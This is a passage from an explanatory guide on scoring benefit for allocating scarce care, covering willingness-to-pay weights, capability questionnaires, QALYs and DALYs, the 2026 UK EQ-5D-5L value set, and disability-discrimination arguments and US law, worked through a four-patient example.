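| Unweighted total | $28.2 million | $21.2 million |
| Distributional weight | 0.35 | 2.83 |
| Weighted total | $10.0 million | $59.8 million |

The unweighted sum favours the rich area, although the same programme would save three times as many lives in the poor one. Distributional weights correct for this by counting a dollar for more when it belongs to a poorer person. The basic formula that Ferranna and colleagues use is

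w = (y / y_median)^(−ε),

where y is a person's income and ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The table uses their suggested value of 1.5, which makes a dollar worth about 2.8 times as much to someone on half the median income as to someone on the median.

These weights adjust only for how much good a dollar does for different people. A priority weight makes a benefit count for more when it goes to someone worse off. Ferranna and colleagues treat that as a separate ethical choice and offer a second set of weights for it.

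The value of ε still matters a lot. If it is 1, the weights in this example cancel the effect of income, so each death prevented counts the same in both areas. At 1.5, a death prevented in the poor area counts twice as much as one in the rich area, and at 2, four times as much. According to Ferranna and colleagues, estimates for rich countries often fall between 1 and 2. US government guidance from 2023 proposed 1.4, but the HHS figures for 2026 cite the 2003 version of that guidance.

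Analysts often use a simpler method to avoid favouring the rich, which is to apply one average value of a statistical life to everyone. This works well enough unless they also add distributional weights, which would correct for a bias the analysts had already removed. With ε at 1.5, a death prevented in the poor area would then count eight times as much as one in the rich area. Ferranna and colleagues therefore tell analysts to adjust the average value for each group's income before applying the weights.

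With those precautions, money is a reasonable unit for comparing programmes across departments. It is much less useful when an agency has to choose between Ana and Ben, because the amount each would pay depends on how much money they have and is a poor measure of what they need.

### Capability questionnaires

ICECAP-A, a capability questionnaire for adults, has five questions, which cover feeling settled and secure, having love and friendship, being independent, achieving and progressing, and having enjoyment. Each has four possible answers, from no capability to full capability. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the questions use phrases such as "I am able to" in order to measure what people can do, which may differ from what they do.

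The answers can combine in 1,024 ways, too many for anyone to value one by one. Flynn and colleagues therefore interviewed 413 British adults and showed each one 16 imaginary lives. One might combine a high level of achievement with little love or friendship. For each life, people picked the best thing about it and the worst. The researchers used these choices to estimate a value for every answer, then rescaled the values so that the worst answers to all five questions add up to 0 and the best add up to 1. A person's score is the sum of their five values. Security and love each account for about 22 per cent of the scale, and the other three questions for about 18 per cent each.

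The steps between answers are unequal. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* gives the values for love and friendship in a related questionnaire for older people. Moving from none of the love and friendship a person wants to a little adds 0.147 to the score, while moving from a lot to all of it adds only 0.021. Flynn and colleagues found the same general pattern in ICECAP-A. So a plain sum of capability scores favours people with very little, even without a priority weight.

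The evidence that ICECAP-A measures what it should is encouraging but incomplete. In the Hungarian survey reported in *Capability of well-being*, scores differed as expected across levels of health, income and education, but this does not show how well the questionnaire detects the effect of a service. The average score was 0.89 out of 1, and the top answer was the most common on every question except achievement, which leaves little room to record improvements for people who are already doing fairly well. *Comparing the measurement properties of the ICECAP-A and ICECAP-O instruments* reports that ICECAP-A may show larger benefits from health care than ICECAP-O, the version for older people, so an agency should not switch between them during a comparison.

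Researchers also sometimes borrow weights from another country. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* scored Chinese parents' answers with British weights because no Chinese ones existed, though Sen expected weights to vary between societies.

A deeper problem is that ICECAP-A still relies on what people say about their own lives. Sen introduced capability partly because a disabled man might be content with very little, but the same man might also report that he can have all the enjoyment he wants. Questions about specific abilities, such as whether he can leave the house, would be less affected by his contentment.

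The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is more specific. It covers eight parts of life that social care can affect:

- control over daily life
- how people spend their time
- social participation
- personal safety
- food and drink
- personal cleanliness and comfort
- the cleanliness and comfort of the home
- dignity

*Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies* (Rand, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how people rate each domain of quality of life on four levels, and how a formula based on surveyed preferences turns the ratings into a score between −0.17 and 1.00. Zero stands for being dead, so the formula treats the worst combinations of ratings as worse than death.

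In ASCOT's interview version, people report how they are doing now and how they think they would be doing without their services. The difference between the two scores is the gain. This unusual feature would suit an allocation system because it estimates the benefit of help, which risk scores do not measure. Its weakness is that people have to guess how they would be doing without services.

Rand and colleagues, several of whom work at the research unit that distributes ASCOT, report that studies have found its measurement properties acceptable or good. *An assessment of the construct validity of the ASCOT measure* tested it on 301 older people receiving home care in England. The results supported six of the eight questions, with weaker evidence for food and drink and for dignity. Researchers have since used ASCOT, or planned to, in 15 randomised trials. Rand and colleagues warn against shortening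 it, because two completed studies that used a single question found no effect, perhaps because four answer levels were too coarse to detect one.

There is also a version for unpaid carers, which addresses part of the complaint about counting only a patient's health. The 1,001 Austrians surveyed in *What's important when caring for a loved one?* put particular value on carers having time and space to themselves, doing things they enjoy, and controlling their daily lives.

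### Who gets the two places under a capability score

In the running example, the gain in capability is the change in a person's score multiplied by the number of years the change lasts. Ana and Ben will die without treatment, so each of them has a score of 0 without a place.

| | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | 20 × (0.85 − 0.35) | 10.0 |
| Ana | 10 × 0.90 | 9.0 |
| Ben | 10 × 0.75 | 7.5 |
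| Carla | 20 × (0.80 − 0.60) | 4.0 |

A plain sum gives the two places to Dev and Ana. Ben's disability lowers his capability score from 0.90 to 0.75, so saving his life for ten years earns 1.5 points less than doing the same for Ana. Measuring capability instead of health reduces this penalty but does not remove it.

The calculation also treats being dead as 0. That fits ASCOT, but zero on ICECAP-A means having no capability. Flynn and colleagues deliberately kept it that way, noting that dead people have no capability but that someone with none is not necessarily as badly off as if they were dead. They never asked people to compare any of the lives with death, so the scores alone cannot show how saving a life compares with improving one. If people placed death at −0.15 on the same scale, Ana's gain would rise to 10.5 and she would overtake Dev. If they placed it anywhere below −0.25, Ben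 would overtake Dev too and take his place. An agency that wants to use ICECAP-A for life-saving treatment should first find out where people place death on the scale, by asking them to trade capability against length of life.

### Which departments could share a metric

Broader metrics make it easier for departments to compare their spending, but they also give each department more to measure that it cannot influence.

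| Metric | What it counts | Who judges | Who could share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood reports | How people feel at the time | The person | Any department, if length of life is not at stake |
| QALY | Length of life and health | Patients describe their health; public surveys set the weights | Health services |
| Life satisfaction (WELLBY) | A person's verdict on their life, over time | The person | Any department |
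| Willingness to pay | Anything people would give up money for | People, through choices and surveys; analysts choose averages and weights | Any department comparing programmes |
| ICECAP-A | Five broad capabilities | The person describes their life; a public survey sets the values | Health, social care and other adult services |
| ASCOT | Eight parts of life that social care affects | The person or a proxy describes their life; surveyed preferences set the values | Home care, day care and care homes |

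## Compute a health score in QALYs or DALYs

Dev, who came first under the capability score, comes last under a health score. To calculate it, an agency needs a description of each person's state of health, a number for how good that state is, and an estimate of how long that state will last.

### From a questionnaire to a number

The description usually comes from EQ-5D, the questionnaire that NICE prefers for adults. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, EQ-5D-5L, people choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. Their answers form a five-digit profile, from 11111 for no problems to 55555 for the worst possible state. There are 3,125 possible profiles, compared with 243 in the older EQ-5D-3L, which has three levels.

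A value set then converts the profile into a health weight. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes it as a scoring table, with a deduction for each level of each problem:

health weight = 1 − (mobility + self-care + activities + pain + anxiety deductions).

Suppose slight mobility problems lower a person's health weight by 0.05 and severe pain lowers it by 0.35 (both figures are invented). Starting from 1 for full health, someone with the profile 21141 then has a health weight of 0.60. A full table needs 20 such deductions, four for each question. Health economists use surveys of the public to decide, for example, how bad severe pain is compared with being unable to wash.

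### Trading years for health

The UK's surveys use a task called time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer compares this with a shorter life in full health, varying the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If seven years in full health are as good as ten years in the state, the state's value is 7/10, or 0.7.

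Some states are so bad that a respondent would rather die at once than spend ten years in them. In that case, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years would be as good as the whole twenty. If the answer is x, the state's value v satisfies 10 + 10v = x, so v = (x − 10)/10. Someone who judges four healthy years to be as good as the twenty gives the state a value of −0.6. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, planned the latest UK survey around this task. The task cannot record a value below −1, because a respondent at −1 has already given up all twenty years, so their statistical model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower".

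*Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) names two other common tasks. In a standard gamble, people say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of full health. In a choice experiment, they pick the better of two described states.

No survey could cover all 3,125 states, so the researchers interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of them, with each adult valuing ten. They then estimated the deductions that best fitted the answers and used them to calculate values for the other 3,023 states. This assumes that the deductions add up, so that severe pain lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the person is also depressed. Critics had objected when an earlier survey made the same assumption. Rowen and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence for anything more complicated, and that testing every combination would take an unmanageable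 number of states.

*Valuing health-related quality of life*, by Devlin and colleagues (2018), reported that earlier survey of 996 people in England. The worst state scored −0.285, and only 5.1 per cent of states fell below zero, compared with over a third in the value set from the 1990s. NICE declined to use the 2018 values after independent reviewers criticised the data, partly because too many answers were easy values such as 0 and 0.5. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports a score of −0.567 for the worst state in the new survey, close to the 1990s figure of −0.594. The public seems unlikely to have changed its mind and then changed it back, so much of the difference probably comes from how researchers asked the question and modelled the answers.

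Negative weights can make keeping someone alive count as harm. Five years at −0.567 come to −2.8 QALYs, so a system maximising QALYs would leave a treatment place empty rather than give it to someone who would live in that state. An agency could replace negative weights with 0 when it decides whose life to save, but it should keep them for other decisions. Otherwise, relieving someone's agony from −0.5 to 0 would add no QALYs.

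### Multiply by the years

The QALY gain is the number of years a person would live with treatment, multiplied by their health weight, minus the same product without treatment. The last column below is based on an assumed cost of £200,000 per place.

| | Calculation | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 × 0.85 | 8.5 | £23,500 |
| Carla | 20 × (0.80 − 0.40) | 8.0 | £25,000 |
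| Ben | 10 × 0.60 | 6.0 | £33,300 |
| Dev | 20 × (0.60 − 0.50) | 2.0 | £100,000 |

Ana and Carla get the two places. Discounting would narrow Carla's lead over Ben, because her gain is spread over 20 years and his over ten. At 3 per cent a year, she leads by 5.95 QALYs to 5.12, and at 7 per cent by only 4.24 to 4.21.

An agency with a fixed number of places can stop at the ranking. NICE has no fixed number of places, since it judges one treatment at a time, so it compares the cost per QALY with a threshold:

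cost per QALY = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care).

If the result is below the threshold, NICE normally considers the treatment good value. The threshold represents what else the health service could do with the money.

### DALYs

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the main unit in global studies of disease, treats the same things as losses. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and an agency tries to avert as many as it can:

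DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × disability weight).

Disability weights reverse the scale of health weights, with 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as being dead. They cannot go above 1, so DALYs cannot represent states worse than being dead. If each disability weight is 1 minus the health weight, Ana loses ten years of healthy life without treatment and 1.5 with it. Treatment therefore averts 8.5 DALYs, which equals her QALY gain, and the other three figures match too.

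In practice, QALYs and DALYs can give different results for the same treatment. Studies of disease burden compare each death with a standard life expectancy, regardless of how long that person was likely to live. Suppose the standard table gives someone of Ana's age 40 more years. An analyst who counts her death as averted and ignores that she will die in ten years would credit her treatment with averting 38.5 DALYs. Subtracting the 30 years lost at that later death brings the figure back to 8.5.

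DALY weights are assigned to health conditions, whereas EQ-5D weights depend on people's answers to a questionnaire. This can make DALYs easier for software to calculate, because medical records already contain diagnoses but often lack questionnaire answers. But two people with the same diagnosis and recorded severity get the same weight, even if one can barely leave the house.

In the 1990s, panels of health workers set the disability weights for DALYs by weighing groups of people against each other. For example, they decided how many people with a condition should have their lives extended in place of 1,000 healthy people. For the 2010 revision, researchers instead described two people to members of the public and asked which one was healthier. They also asked about preventing deaths and preventing illness, so that they could place the answers on a scale from full health to death.

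The weight for blindness fell from 0.594 in the 2004 list to 0.195 in the 2010 list, largely because the compilers had decided to measure health rather than welfare, and a person can be blind without being ill. The change reduced the burden of twenty years of blindness from 11.9 DALYs to 3.9. The measured benefit of an operation that restored sight therefore fell by about two-thirds, even though the operation helped the patient just as much.

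### A higher threshold

The UK changed both its threshold and its value set in 2026. NICE (2025) announced that its standard threshold would rise in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, and it now lists the change as complete. Ben's treatment costs £33,300 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one.

The government made the decision, partly to improve business conditions for drug companies. NICE was already recommending 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the higher threshold to add three to five more. Marshall (2026), *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports the industry's estimate. Neither figure accounts for the patients who lose out if the money comes from other parts of the health service.

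### A new value set

The second change, which was less visible but may matter more, replaced the health weights NICE uses. The old weights came from a survey in the early 1990s, and NICE converted patients' answers to the newer questionnaire so that it could keep using them. The new weights come from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026).

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, reran the economic models behind 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights and left everything else alone. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) gives the median changes:

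| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +14% | −12% |
| Other conditions, lengthens life | 11 | +10% | −9% |
| Other conditions, improves quality of life only | 11 | −37% | +59% |

In the middle group, the cost per QALY fell in seven cases and rose in four. In the other two groups, every result went the same way.

Both value sets run from just under −0.55 to 1, but the new one gives most health states higher values that are closer together. The average value across all possible states is 0.322, up from 0.137 in the old set. The old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with extreme problems in at least one area, which was 211 of its 243 states.

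A medicine that lengthens life adds years in an imperfect health state, and each added year is worth more if that state has a higher weight. A medicine that only improves quality of life moves people from a worse state to a better one, so its benefit is smaller if the weights of the two states are closer together.

The running example can show how much this matters. Suppose a new value set shrinks every deduction by a quarter, so that Carla's untreated weight rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and her treated weight from 0.80 to 0.85. Her gain falls from 8.0 QALYs to 6.0. Ben's weight rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and his gain rises from 6.0 to 7.0. Ben takes Carla's place, though her pain is as bad as it was and the treatment works as well as it did. Any reduction of more than a sixth would have been enough. (The real change is less uniform than this, and some pairs of states even swap order.)

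The new threshold does not cancel the effect. Before 2026, the upper limit was £30,000 per QALY for both cancer and migraine medicines. With the new limit of £35,000 and the median changes above, a cancer medicine can now cost up to about £39,800 per QALY measured with the old weights, but a migraine medicine only about £22,000.

That calculation is rough, and NICE gives reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The 59 per cent figure is based on 11 results from ten appraisals. Most of those medicines produced very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down, and NICE says its confidential price data suggest little harm to patients' access. But *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, tested 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions.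 The ABPI has an obvious interest in saying so, but its test showed the same general pattern.

### Did the public change its mind?

NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* attributes the shift to people now being less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. It adds that the questionnaire, interviews and statistics also changed. The results cannot separate these causes.

The weights within the total have also changed. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research group OHE, notes that anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less. Pain still counts for the most. A treatment for depression might therefore do better than the table above suggests.

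OHE's more basic point is that time trade-off questions are about people's own lives. When researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents would put better quality of life ahead of more time, roughly the opposite of what the new value set favors. People can consistently hold both views, since what they would choose for themselves need not be what they think the state should fund. But an agency that calls its value set "the public's preferences" has chosen to use only the preferences people have for their own lives.

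### Who could lose, and what NICE adopted

NICE did not hide the likely losers. Its equality assessment, NICE's *Modular update* (2026), expects a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, specifically those whose treatments do not lengthen life. NICE names people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who may be affected. Others should gain, including people with cancer, which counts as a disability in UK law. (Whether QALYs discriminate in general is a separate question.)

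NICE responded by briefing its committees rather than changing the numbers. Committees can already be flexible about the threshold when a treatment reduces health inequalities, and can accept other measures where EQ-5D works badly for a condition. This may help, but it depends on a committee noticing the problem each time.

On 27 August 2026, after a public consultation, NICE confirmed in an interim methods statement that it was adopting the new value set for medicine appraisals and guidelines. Lamb reports that it replaces the old one. Under NICE's April plan, the change would apply only to evaluations that began after the new rules came out, and NICE would not reopen old recommendations just to update the weights. If that plan stands, two similar medicines could get different recommendations because one evaluation began a few months earlier.

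### Software that treats the value set as fixed

A committee can at least discuss a change like this. Software may have the old deductions buried in a lookup table or in the training data of a model that predicts health weights, and it will keep producing plausible scores after the official values change.

Partial updates are also a risk, because a system that mixed old and new scoring methods would rank people partly by which formula had scored them. In *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, Mumford, Candlish and colleagues compared the new weights with those from NICE's conversion method for all 3,125 health states. The two differed by more than 0.05 in 70.5 per cent of states. With the conversion method, 11.4 per cent of one-step declines in health raised the score, which never happened with the new value set. These figures count rare states as heavily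 as common ones, so the share of patients affected could be quite different.

The simplest protection is to store people's five answers and apply the value set last. If an agency lacks the answers and has to predict them, it can do much the same thing. The model should predict the chance p that a person would choose each level on each question, and the software can then compute

expected health weight = 1 − Σ (p × deduction),

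summed over every question and level. When the deductions change, the agency replaces 20 numbers and does not have to retrain the model. A model trained to predict the weight directly has no such separation, so it needs new training data.

Before switching, the agency should also rerun past decisions under the old and new values, as Biz and colleagues did. It could then test how much the values would have to change to swap the last person helped with the first person refused. Cutting the deductions by one-sixth would swap Carla and Ben, and successive surveys differ by more than that on some health states. A gap that small is a poor reason to treat one of them and turn the other away.

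## Check the health score for disability discrimination

In the QALY ranking, Ben's ten added years counted as 6.0 QALYs and Ana's as 8.5, so he did not get a place. The whole difference comes from his mobility disability, which does not affect how well the treatment works. The objection to the QALY is therefore that it gives less value to extending a disabled person's life, solely because of a disability unrelated to the treatment.

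### Why the discount falls on saving lives

People often stretch the charge to cover every use of QALYs, but the arithmetic changes when a treatment improves quality of life. Suppose a disability lowers a person's health weight by d. A treatment that adds T years, at a weight that would otherwise be w, earns

T × (w − d).

The disability therefore costs the person T × d QALYs, which for Ben is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If a treatment instead raises someone's weight from w₀ to w₁ for T years, it earns

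T × [(w₁ − d) − (w₀ − d)] = T × (w₁ − w₀),

and the disability cancels out. If Carla had Ben's disability as well as her pain, her weight would rise from 0.15 to 0.55 instead of from 0.40 to 0.80, and treating her would still earn 8.0 QALYs. A low starting weight can even help the claimant, because someone at 0.40 has more room to improve than someone at 0.80.

A disability's deduction cancels out of the gain from treatment only if deductions simply add up, as they do in the new UK value set. The old value set took an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem. If doctors relieved the extreme pain of a patient who was permanently confined to bed, her score did not regain that 0.269, whereas the score of a patient who could walk did. Questionnaires can have a similar effect. Someone whose disability already puts them at the worst answer for usual activities cannot give a worse one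 when they fall ill, so curing the illness cannot improve their answer. Treatments that improve quality of life therefore need checking for discrimination too, though they usually show less of it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen, 2025) uses the word "discrimination" to mean treating some people worse than others because of the group they belong to, whether or not doing so is wrong.

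A policy discriminates directly if it explicitly refers to disabled people. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines in Alabama told hospitals to withhold ventilators from people with "severe or profound mental retardation" (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025, *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation*). A policy discriminates indirectly if it doesn't mention disabled people but burdens them out of proportion to the good it does for others.

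A QALY calculation bases its discount on answers about things like walking and washing, not on whether someone is disabled, so it looks more like indirect discrimination. In software, there is little difference between the direct and indirect kinds. A model discriminates directly if it lowers the weight it gives Ben because of a disability field, and indirectly if it does so because of his wheelchair claims, but he may get the same score either way.

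### Double jeopardy

John Harris, who proposed the lottery for life-saving treatment, made the best-known objection in the 1980s, which he called double jeopardy. Ben's disability already puts him at a disadvantage, and ranking patients by QALYs then makes that disadvantage a reason to save someone else. The objection rests on Harris's view that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to do so, however long or good their remaining life would be.

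Peter Singer and colleagues defended the QALY in 1995 by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Suppose a self-interested person has an even chance of being Ana or Ben, and there is only one place. Any rule that fills the place gives this person a one-in-two chance of surviving, but saving Ana gives an expected 4.25 QALYs, compared with 3.0 for saving Ben and about 3.6 for a coin toss. Saving Ana therefore offers the person a better life if they survive, without lowering their chance of survival. On this view, the ranking is fair to Ben because he would have agreed to it in advance.

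The reply works if the weights are right, but the figure of 0.60 comes from members of the public imagining a state of health, and people who live with disabilities often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. It also seems odd to hold Ben to the gamble that is supposed to justify the result, because he has always been disabled and so never faced it. Even a self-interested person might give up 0.6 of an expected QALY to live in a society that does not rank its citizens this way.

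### Does the discount measure the right thing?

The philosopher Frances Kamm accepts that a disability can make life worse but doubts that it weakens a person's claim to be saved. In an example that Nielsen quotes, a person's only alternative to death is a life with a health score of 0.5. That person might reasonably spend as much money and endure as much suffering to keep that life as someone else would to keep a life with a score of 1. The same person might also risk death for a chance of full health.

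In the time trade-off surveys used to set health weights, people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Ben doesn't have that option. He can either live as he is or die, and a weight of 0.60 is poor evidence that he has less at stake in that choice than Ana.

The same reasoning applies to length of life, which is a problem for Kamm. Someone with five years left may want them as badly as another person wants ten. Harris accepts that length of life therefore should not count, but Kamm thinks it should, so she adds an argument from respect. She argues that a disability is part of what someone is like while alive, so ranking people by it treats some types of person as worth less, whereas the number of years they have left does not describe a type of person. Nielsen objects that Kamm never explains why an agency must ignore disability in particular.

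Albertsen and colleagues trace another objection to the philosopher Dan Brock. The objection is that a disability should not count when it is unrelated to the condition being treated, even if it shortens life. That would protect Ben, but not a patient whose disability made an operation less likely to work or more expensive. Bioethicists often find those reasons for giving a patient lower priority easier to accept.

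Elizabeth Barnes challenges the weight itself in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that disability is a "mere difference" that does not in itself make a life worse, and that most of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. If she is right, part of the deduction for Ben's mobility is due to a lack of ramps and lifts.

Removing the deduction in response would create a new problem, because preventing paralysis would then add no QALYs for mobility. A defender of Barnes can answer that becoming disabled is harmful even if being disabled is not. That seems plausible, but QALYs measure time spent in states of health and don't count the harm of moving from one state to another. Kamm's position is easier to put into practice. The agency can keep the deduction when it measures improvements in mobility and ignore it when it decides whose life to save, without first settling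 how bad it is to be disabled.

### When survival counts as a loss

*The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) focuses on people whose health weight is below zero. A 2020 draft describes Alice, whose weight is −0.1. A free treatment would give her ten more years in the same state, which the QALY calculation counts as a loss of 1 QALY. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the calculation would favour treating her only if the treatment saved the health service more than £20,000.

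Only Alice could lose anything by living, and she can refuse the treatment if she would rather die. Schneider concludes that accepting life-extending treatment shows that a patient values their life, although this does not apply to young children or unconscious patients. The survey respondents whose answers produced the negative weight did not contradict this, since they were judging only what they would want for themselves.

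Schneider estimates that about one in twenty adults in England lived in a health state that the 1990s value set placed below zero. The share is probably lower with the new value set, which gives most states higher values.

The argument is convincing, but it achieves less than the title suggests. Schneider wants every added year of life to count as at least zero. If Alice's years count as exactly zero, the system no longer treats her survival as harmful, but it will still refuse her any life-extending treatment that costs money. Ben gains nothing, because his weight was already positive.

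### Length of life and quality of life

Nielsen separates two sources of disadvantage that most critics treat as one. He imagines two groups of ten patients who need life-extending treatment. Group A has one disabled patient and group B has five. Treatment gives each non-disabled patient 20 more years, with each year weighted at 1, and each disabled patient 15 more years, with each year weighted at 0.8. Treating group A therefore produces 192 QALYs, compared with 160 for group B.

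Group A gains 195 years of life and group B gains 175, and this difference accounts for 20 of the 32 QALYs in that gap. The other 12 come from the health weight. Nielsen calls the first part quantitative discrimination and the second qualitative, and argues that the first is easier to justify.

Nielsen's reason is that a public body has no authority to compare how much different people's lives matter to them, even if it knows everything about their plans and preferences. It can still consider how long a benefit would last. If two children are equally keen on the piano and only one can have it, Nielsen would give it to the child who could play for ten years rather than the child who could play for one, without asking which of them played better. By this reasoning, Ana and Ben in the running example are equal, because they differ only qualitatively.

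The argument makes sense only as a rule about extending life. Carla's treatment adds no years, so an agency that refused to judge quality of life could not credit her with any benefit. Counting years can also be unfair. If some disabled people die early because they had poor medical care, a system that favours longer survival will put them at a disadvantage again. Nielsen's claim allows for this. He argues only that the quantitative kind of discrimination is *more* justifiable, which could be true even if both kinds were wrong.

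### What 1,100 people in the UK thought

In July 2023, Albertsen and colleagues tested whether the public finds any of these justifications persuasive. They described two patients, Adam and Bob, who have an equal need for cataract surgery. Bob also has arthritis, and the hospital decides that only Adam is eligible because treating Bob would be less cost-effective.

Each respondent read one of seven versions. Five gave a reason for the decision, and two controls gave none. One control called arthritis a "condition" instead of a "disability". Respondents rated how wrong the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

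| Reason the hospital emphasised | Average wrongness |
|---|---|
| None | 5.81 |
| Lower quality of life | 5.74 |
| Lower economic productivity | 5.70 |
| None ("condition" wording) | 5.63 |
| Surgery less effective | 5.62 |
| Shorter life expectancy | 5.55 |
| Surgery more expensive | 5.52 |

People condemned the decision regardless of the reason, and the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.34). This result offers little support for Nielsen's distinction, although he cites earlier studies in which the public seemed to treat length and quality of life differently.

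The design may have hidden some differences. Every version told respondents that arthritis reduces life expectancy, quality of life and employability, so respondents who were then given one of these as a reason had already read it. The scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room to vary. And because cataract surgery is fairly cheap, respondents may have wondered why the hospital could not treat both men.

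A larger limitation is that the surgery would not save anyone's life. Albertsen and colleagues see no reason to expect people to be more tolerant of discrimination in emergencies, but they did not test this. Also, a normal QALY calculation would not usually lower Bob's score for his quality of life, because the deduction for arthritis appears both before and after the surgery and cancels out. Respondents may therefore have been condemning a calculation that few health economists would make. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike refusing a disabled man a routine operation, but weak evidence about how they would judge the case of Ana and Ben.

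### Group averages protect Ben, and individual predictions do not

Defenders of the QALY reply that, in practice, agencies compare treatments rather than rank patients. They use average figures for all patients with a condition, and if a treatment is good value, every one of those patients can have it. The philosopher Greg Bognar therefore accuses critics of showing only that someone could use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate, and then concluding that agencies do.

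The running example shows how the protection works. Suppose 100 people have the illness that Ana and Ben share, treatment costs £200,000, and the agency will pay up to £30,000 per QALY. If five of the 100 are like Ben and the rest are like Ana, the average health weight after treatment is about 0.84 and the cost is about £23,900 per QALY, so the agency approves the treatment and Ben gets it. His disability slightly lowers the group's average, but nobody is denied treatment because of it.

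The protection weakens as the share of disabled patients rises. If 95 of the 100 are like Ben, the cost is about £32,700 per QALY and the agency refuses everyone, including the five like Ana. With these figures, the agency starts refusing treatment once about 73 per cent of patients are disabled. So using averages can still disadvantage disabled people when a treatment is for a condition that mostly affects them, as Nielsen points out in reply to Bognar.

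A system that predicts a separate health weight for each person removes the protection altogether. In the mixed group, Ben's treatment was worth 8.4 QALYs, the same as everyone else's. With an individual prediction it is worth 6.0, and he has to compete with people whose treatment is worth 8.5. The defence relied on the agency not knowing, or not using, the facts that distinguish Ben from the average patient, but a machine-learning model is designed to find such facts.

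Better predictions would not help. Changing the target reduced the bias in the American health score that predicted spending, but here the model could predict Ben's questionnaire answers perfectly and he would still lose his place because of his disability. The model would pass an accuracy test, and deleting the disability field would achieve little if the model could infer his disability from his equipment and home-care records.

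An agency can restore protection against disability discrimination by giving everyone's added years of life the same health weight and using individual predictions only for improvements in quality of life. Several alternatives to the QALY develop this idea. Agencies can still make this choice before they buy a system that ranks named people by QALYs.

### Limits in US law

For Medicare, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 already distinguishes between extending life and improving it. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research* bars the health secretary from using findings from the research institute that the act created in a way that treats extending a disabled person's life as "of lower value" than extending a non-disabled person's. It also bars the secretary from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for Medicare coverage or payment. But the act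 does allow comparisons of how well different treatments extend life, even when the difference is due to a patient's disability, which makes its approach close to Nielsen's distinction.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added a similar rule for Medicare's drug price negotiations. Under the U.S. Code, officials must consider how well a drug works for groups such as disabled people, but must not treat extending their lives as less valuable than extending other people's lives. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) supported this wording but complained that it did not make clear how far earlier law already restricts the use of QALYs.

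These limits concern only Medicare, and HHS still puts a dollar value on QALYs when it analyses regulations. An allocation system run by a hospital or a state is more likely to come under the federal rule 45 CFR 84.57. HHS issued it in May 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination in federally funded programmes.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) covers any tool that "discounts the value of life extension" because of a disability. Recipients of federal money may not use such a tool to refuse disabled people a service or give them a worse chance of getting it. The ban extends to contracts and licences, so it still applies if an agency buys the score from a vendor.

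In *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities Receiving Federal* (2024), HHS explained that the rule does not ban the QALY outright. Academics can still use it, and a state Medicaid agency may consult a study that contains QALY-based prices, provided the agency relies on figures that do not discount life extension.

Some commenters wanted the rule to cover discounts on quality of life too. HHS refused, saying that measuring gains in quality often benefits disabled people. Refusing someone treatment because of their low quality of life would probably still break a neighbouring rule, § 84.56. HHS also rejected arguments from the QALY's defenders. It said a penalty on life extension is unlawful even if credit for better quality of life fully offsets it, and even if the score is "only one step" in a decision.

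If a hospital covered by the rule used QALYs to put Ana ahead of Ben, it would therefore probably break the rule. Putting Carla ahead of Dev because treatment would improve her quality of life more would probably not breach § 84.57. The rule is less clear about ranking people by expected years of life. It forbids discounting the value of added life, which is different from predicting that someone will gain fewer years. But HHS lists long-term survival prospects among the factors that "can be discriminatory" in the algorithms states and hospitals used to ration critical care during the pandemic. HHS also says Section 504 already applies to AI, though it wanted more information before writing specific rules.

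### What *Texas v. Kennedy* changed

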